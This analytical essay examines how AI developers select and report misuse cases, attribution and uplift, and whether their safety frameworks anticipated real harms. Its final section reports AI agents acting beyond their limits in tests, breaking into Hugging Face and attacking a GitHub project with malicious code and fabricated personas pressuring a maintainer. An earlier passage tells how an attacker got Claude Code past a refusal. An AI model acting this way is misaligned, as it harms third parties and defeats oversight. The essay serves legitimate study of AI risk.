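Suppose two companies each ban 1,000 hackers in a year. At each company, 990 want help with scripts and emails, and ten run AI agents inside victims' networks. The first company publishes ten cases chosen at random, so there is about a 90 percent chance that none involves an agent. The second publishes the ten most novel cases, all of which involve agents. Readers of the first report would probably conclude that hackers use AI as an assistant, while readers of the second would conclude that AI runs the attacks.

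Suppose that a year later, 40 hackers on each service use agents. The first company still has about a 66 percent chance of publishing none of these cases, and the second again publishes ten. Neither report is likely to show that the number of such attacks has quadrupled.

No company is known to follow either way of choosing cases exactly. But how companies chose their cases may explain part of the contrast in autumn 2025, when OpenAI wrote about hackers adding AI to old methods and Anthropic described an agent that did most of the work in an espionage campaign. Anthropic's case showed that such a campaign was possible, and OpenAI's cases didn't contradict that, so both accounts could be accurate.

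The published totals are hard to use. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* repeated OpenAI's October 2025 figure of more than 40 networks, although OpenAI had published several more cases since then. The article also called that month's disclosure OpenAI's sixth public threat report, when the company had already published at least eight. CNA noted that OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts were behind the Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026.

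### Judging uplift without a comparison group

Investigators can't compare criminals with a similar group that had no AI, as Hong and colleagues did with novices, and their substitutes have weaknesses.

Anthropic often judges what users could do alone from the help they asked for. But people tend to ask about what they find difficult, so their questions show their weaknesses but leave out much of what they already know. If a programmer wrote 30 parts of a hacking tool himself and had Claude write another ten, Anthropic would see only the ten and could easily conclude that he was unable to program.

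Comparing a group's work before and after it adopted AI avoids this problem, but the group may also have improved because it hired a better programmer or gained experience. When a user combines several companies' models, no developer can work out how much its own model contributed.

The reports contain a few accidental comparisons. OpenAI found that some posts in an influence operation got tens of thousands of views while others from the same AI-generated batch got almost none. Since the same model had written all of them, OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably a main cause. This is good evidence about how distribution affects views, but it doesn't show whether posts written by people would have done better or worse. Researchers could test that by having the same accounts publish both kinds.

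Refusals and bans come closer to an experiment on uplift. After ChatGPT refused to help plan the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, the user's later status reports suggested that the police had launched it anyway. So ChatGPT wasn't essential, although the police may have used another model. The North Korean hackers Anthropic locked out in 2024 also continued their campaign.

Developers could learn more from such cases by measuring an operation's public activity before and after a ban. If a network's output fell from 100 posts a day to 20 and stayed there, the network had probably relied on AI for much of its work. But public exposure can change what operators do. OpenAI quotes VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign influence online, as finding that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta reported on it. A fall in visible AI use may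 mean operators have learned to hide it.

### Why outsiders can't easily check attribution

Much of the evidence for attributing a campaign is in private conversations. HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the campaign about American data centres to people who probably worked at a private Chinese technology firm with provincial government clients. OpenAI said the users had asked ChatGPT to edit their internal work reports. Such documents are valuable to investigators, but other researchers can't examine the originals.

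The Chinese Embassy in Washington told reporters it wasn't familiar with OpenAI's research and opposed "groundless" attacks on China. This is weak evidence against the attribution, because an embassy would probably deny a real operation too.

Outside specialists can also disagree about who carried out an attack, even when they have technical evidence. In July 2026, Microsoft attributed a hacking campaign on hotel Wi-Fi networks to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments link to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. CPO Magazine reported that the security company ReliaQuest had linked a similar campaign to Forest Blizzard, a group in Russian military intelligence. Microsoft thought the two groups shared methods but worked independently. Readers can therefore be more confident that the hackers were Russian than that they belonged to a particular agency.

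Outsiders have even more trouble telling whether AI wrote something. Naushad UzZaman, a co-founder of Blackbird.AI, said in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that there was no reliable way to detect AI-generated content in 2024. Researchers can show that a network of accounts is fake, but they usually have to take the developer's word that its model wrote the posts.

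### Commercial and political motives

Developers can gain from making AI sound dangerous, especially if they also sell protection against it. On the web page with its May 2026 report, Google invites readers to ask for a product demonstration. Google also used its announcement of the zero-day case to promote its own defences, including an AI agent called Big Sleep, but it hedged its claims about the attack itself.

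Some reports also serve a developer's political interests. When OpenAI exposed the campaign against data centres, it called the centres "a foundation of US technological leadership". OpenAI depends on them, and a careless reader might conclude that opposition to them was largely Chinese propaganda. HNGN reported that Americans were roughly split over having data centres in their communities, and Ben Nimmo of OpenAI rightly told reporters that the operation hadn't created the debate.

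A developer can also benefit from low ratings. If OpenAI finds that an operation reached almost nobody, that implies its product did little damage.

Cases that developers choose not to publish are probably a bigger problem than cases they invent or exaggerate. The strongest commercial pressure may be to publish nothing, and OpenAI's bans over questions about biological weapons became public only through a newspaper. Victims or other companies may contradict an exaggerated case, but outsiders are unlikely to notice one that was never published.

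Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos had found thousands of severe zero-days rested on 198 manual reviews. That can be a reasonable method, since a random sample of 198 could show what proportion of the findings were genuine to within about seven percentage points. But readers need to know that the total is an extrapolation and how Anthropic chose the sample.

### What outsiders have confirmed and corrected

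Outside research has led OpenAI to correct at least one of its ratings. OpenAI had put Stop News in Category 3 because of its apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and independent researchers found that these partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had apparently used flaws in the websites to add articles without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category 2.

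OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction. But it had first rated a break-in as if it were cooperation, and it might not have corrected the rating of an operation that attracted less outside attention.

Outsiders also added details to OpenAI's August 2026 case. UNICEF denied being a partner of the International Burke Institute, the supposed research body. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the institute's website was still publishing and still claimed the partnership.

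The best outside check on the hacking reports concerns GTG-20006, the group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the group had compromised at least three companies that operate hotel Wi-Fi, then redirected guests' traffic to infect their devices. Microsoft (2026) had described the same method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch and found compromised hotel networks in several countries. Both companies connected the hackers to Midnight Blizzard and reported that AI supported much of their work.

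Microsoft's report is strong evidence that the attacks were real, but weaker evidence of what AI contributed. The clearest public clue was a malicious program whose consistent style and detailed comments suggested to Microsoft that its author might have used AI. Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so the companies' accounts aren't fully independent.

A finding can also seem better confirmed than it is because a second report repeats it. The 2026 data breach report from Verizon, an American telecommunications company, included some results from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. Guru and colleagues describe this as a partnership, so Verizon's report wasn't a separate test of the findings.

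Tips between companies are more useful because the recipient can look for evidence in its own records, as OpenAI did in the Poipet case and Anthropic in the Kenyan one.

### 191 cases from the press

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, offers a broader but older comparison. The researchers collected media reports of AI misuse from January 2023 to March 2024, using a manual search and software that searches social media, blogs and news sites. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant results, 191 cases remained. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each report to identify the tactics involved.

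The researchers matched tactics to goals 249 times, since one case could involve several tactics. The goal was to influence opinion in 66 of these matches, to make money in 51 and to commit fraud in 45. Only three concerned cyberattacks, one of the main subjects of the companies' threat reports. Images, audio and video accounted for 180 of the 258 uses that the researchers classified by medium, whereas the threat reports deal mostly with text and code.

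Journalists can see a fake video of a politician, but they rarely find out when a hacker asks a chatbot to correct a script. Marchal and colleagues acknowledged that the press favours sensational cases and may miss covert misuse. The small number of reported cyberattacks is therefore poor evidence that hackers seldom used AI.

The review also found conduct that developers could easily miss in their threat reports because it didn't clearly break their rules. For example, consultants to a Philadelphia sheriff used AI to invent flattering news stories for her campaign website. The researchers worried that such practices could mislead voters and weaken trust, even if each seemed minor.

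The press reports and the companies' early threat reports agreed that most misuse relied on easily available AI capabilities and required little technical skill. That agreement is useful because journalists and developers miss different things. But the review of press reports ended before the hacking campaigns that used AI agents, so it can't show whether the pattern lasted.

Marchal and colleagues proposed a shared collection of anonymised cases, modelled on an aviation industry system for safety information. Developers could start by publishing how many accounts they ban for each kind of misuse and how many of those cases had a confirmed victim.

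## Do the differences show that the threat models were wrong?

The differences mostly don't show that the threat models were wrong, though the answer varies by harm. The absence of a biological attack is very weak evidence of whether the companies were right to fear one. Their hacking scenarios were broadly right, but skilled people came closer to fulfilling them than beginners did, and sooner than Anthropic's tests had suggested. Surveillance is the clearest case of a harm the companies foresaw but did too little to prevent. Safeguards also affected what investigators found, but nobody can yet say by how much.

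### Did the companies prepare for the wrong harms?

Most published cases involve fraud, propaganda, surveillance or familiar kinds of hacking, and few come near a safety framework's threshold. One possible reading is that developers directed their best safety work at the wrong problems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broad version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect people to adopt AI gradually and keep control of it, as they have with earlier technologies. If that is right, they wrote, harms such as mass surveillance, inequality and the erosion of trust become "far more important" than catastrophes, because these harms arise when people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests.

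Jiwon Lim made a narrower argument about hacking in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), published by the American think tank CSIS. Lim thought fears of AI-powered zero-days were distracting defenders from the "far more mundane" problem that AI makes existing attacks faster, cheaper and easier to carry out. Lim cited the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attacks by hackers who use AI rose by 89 percent from 2024 to 2025. Most of these attacks used existing methods. Some of the rise may reflect more hackers adopting AI rather than AI causing more attacks.

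Lim's claim that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational" soon looked out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic described operations that had run for hours or days with minimal supervision.

The number of cases outside the frameworks is weak evidence that the companies had the wrong priorities, because developers choose which cases to publish and one severe attack could outweigh thousands of scams. The companies also banned most of this conduct in their usage policies. The models' behavior is better evidence, because frameworks influence what developers test before release and where they put their strongest protections. Anthropic's biological classifiers kept a bird flu researcher on its weakest models, whereas Claude did most of the engineering for Mali's surveillance platform without a reported refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concluded that developers'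 frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and on intimate images made without consent.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not want a surveillance threshold either. They argue that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a task is harmful. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or phishing, so they would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters and browser warnings. The dating apps fit their argument, since no single chat revealed the fraud. But in the Malian case, the consultant asked for a version without the warrant requirement, which gave Claude enough context to identify the task as harmful. Developers could usefully test before release whether a model refuses such openly repressive requests, though disguised ones would still get through.

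### What do three quiet years say about a rare catastrophe?

Developers can reply that they wrote their frameworks for rare catastrophes, so common misuse does not show whether their threat models were right. Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), starts with catastrophic outcomes and then identifies how someone could cause them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found many incidents of fraud and cyberattack, but the evidence on catastrophic risks came mainly from model tests and expert judgement.

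A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe were 5 percent a year, the chance of three years without one would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that a risk of 5 percent a year and no risk at all are equally likely. Three quiet years are certain if there is no risk and 86 percent likely if there is, so the probability they give to the risk being real should fall only from 50 percent to 0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 1), or about 46 percent. If the risk really were 5 percent a year, the chance of seeing only quiet years would not drop below 5 percent until year 59.

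A risk like this can still justify strong precautions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies should base misuse thresholds on expected harm, which is the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability. It also proposes separating the harm AI adds from the harm people would do without it. If AI creates a 5 percent yearly risk of an event that kills 100,000 people, the expected harm is 5,000 deaths a year, even though most years would pass without any.

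But nobody knows the real probability. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters have neither a useful record of similar events nor a precise model, so their estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. If the yearly risk in the example were 0.05 percent, the expected harm would fall from 5,000 deaths to 50. Three years without such an event are too few to show which risk is correct. They don't vindicate the frameworks either, since a company could defend even a fanciful scenario by saying that it hasn't happened yet.

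Failed attempts would be more informative. Suppose 50 people make a serious attempt for every one who succeeds. If the risk of a successful attempt is 5 percent a year, we should expect seven or eight attempts in three years. If developers could detect all of them and found none, the risk would very probably be lower than 5 percent. If they could detect only one in ten, they would have a 47 percent chance of finding none even if the risk were 5 percent. We can't run this test because companies haven't published how many serious attempts they detect or what share they think they miss.

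This defence of the frameworks also works better for biology than for hacking, because a rise in ordinary AI-assisted crime is evidence for OpenAI's fear that familiar attacks would become more common.

### Hacking: a familiar scenario with different people

Developers expected AI agents to automate much of a cyberattack, and hackers later used them that way. Developers arguably got the scenario right, but they misjudged who would carry it out and when.

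*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that thresholds often don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model, so a company may test it without an expert's help and underestimate the danger. In Anthropic's 2025 tests on simulated networks, for example, Claude had no help from experienced operators like GTG-1002's. Similarly, Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, thought Anthropic's Mythos model might succeed in specialised fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems for "whoever brings the expertise".

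Lim reported that CrowdStrike expected moderately resourced groups to gain the most from AI. Such groups know enough to check an AI's output but used to lack the staff for large operations. Lim's best example is a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. One capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to scout hundreds of servers and refine exploits more quickly, but still directed every stage. The operator was neither the amateur described in Google's 2024 framework nor a state intelligence service. The hacktivist and the students in Anthropic's September report were in much the same position.

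Still, the companies were at most partly wrong about who would misuse their models. OpenAI's 2025 thresholds for hacking didn't depend on a particular kind of attacker, and Anthropic had listed both weak groups and states among its concerns before it announced GTG-1002. The amateur who attacks critical infrastructure, a threat Google anticipated, is the clearest example of an expected attacker who hasn't appeared in the reports.

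The frameworks gave no dates, so we can only infer the expected timing from tests and safeguards. Developers seem to have expected some threats too late and others too early. Agents attacked real organisations sooner than Anthropic's tests suggested they could, but Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards before AI could give novices much help in a laboratory.

Anthropic's larger mistake was to set no threshold for hacking in its main framework. Yet more of the changes in one of the company's risk reports were about hacking than about any other subject, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

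The same problem arose when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. The company restricted access because the model had become so much better at hacking, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos #2*. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* noted that Anthropic also said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The policy's written requirements would not have led an outsider to expect this cautious decision.

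### Did safeguards push misuse elsewhere?

Misuse that a safeguard prevents won't produce the victims and finished attacks that fill threat reports. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of its cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, which are its most heavily protected, except for one case of illicit distillation. That case appears to be Zhipu's attempt to collect hacking solutions from Fable.

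Zhipu's switch to two models it thought less protected is some of the best evidence that safeguards move misuse elsewhere. The bird flu researcher and the virologists' platform also turned to less protected models. In all three cases, investigators could connect the choice of model to a safeguard. But none of these cases involved an ordinary criminal hacker, so they don't show why such hackers were absent from Fable and Mythos.

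Limited access could explain much of hackers' absence from Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic initially offered the model only to a small group of major technology companies, and Schneier put the number of companies at fifty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned wider access for February 2026 but delayed it by four months to build safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). Restricting access is itself a safeguard, and apparently a useful one, since GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. But hackers who never reached Mythos couldn't test its classifiers.

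Fable was open to the public, but it was widely available for little more than two of the nine months that Anthropic's report covers (December 2025 to August 2026). Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that Anthropic suspended access. By 30 June the government had lifted the restrictions and cleared Fable for wider release.

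Suppose a report contains 40 cases spread evenly over nine months, and a new model attracts a tenth of all misuse during the two months it is available. We would expect 40 × 2/9 × 1/10, or about 0.9 cases involving the new model. Even if its safeguards did nothing, the chance of finding none would be about 41 percent. The chance would be higher if investigators needed several weeks to find and document each case.

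Some attempted misuse of Fable may also appear in the records as use of Opus. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 answers the hacking requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. If Anthropic used a similar arrangement in the summer, a hacker could have chosen Fable and received help only from Opus.

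Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how many blocked requests looked malicious and what the users who sent them did next. It has reported about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, but that figure doesn't separate criminals from security professionals and biologists whose work the classifiers interrupted.

Safeguards may also explain why novices are rare in the reports. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that model-level protections can stop determined attackers, but accept that they can hinder casual ones. Investigators have little to write about when a beginner gives up after two refusals, while an expert who persists for weeks may become a case study. The shortage of novices is therefore weaker evidence against the companies' threat models than it first appears. Refusals did not stop the hacker in the Mexican case, where Claude Code at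 first refused to scout the targets but was taking part in a live attack within 40 minutes.

### Attacks without a malicious user

Threat reports and misuse scenarios also both miss harm that a model causes without a malicious user, because they assume that a person with bad intentions is using it. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, though no malicious user had directed them. The incident exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls, according to Kumari. The same month, Mythos 5 attacked a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, Kumari reported, but the attack failed. Developers write threat reports about users they have banned, so such incidents appear elsewhere, if at all.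 Other parts of the safety frameworks come closer to describing them. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview considered a model that tampers with the systems of an organisation using it, though Hugging Face was a third party. In April, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argued that policymakers should consider how people might lose control of Mythos as well as how they might misuse it. The July incidents support that argument, because the agents used the same hacking abilities that developers had feared criminals would exploit.
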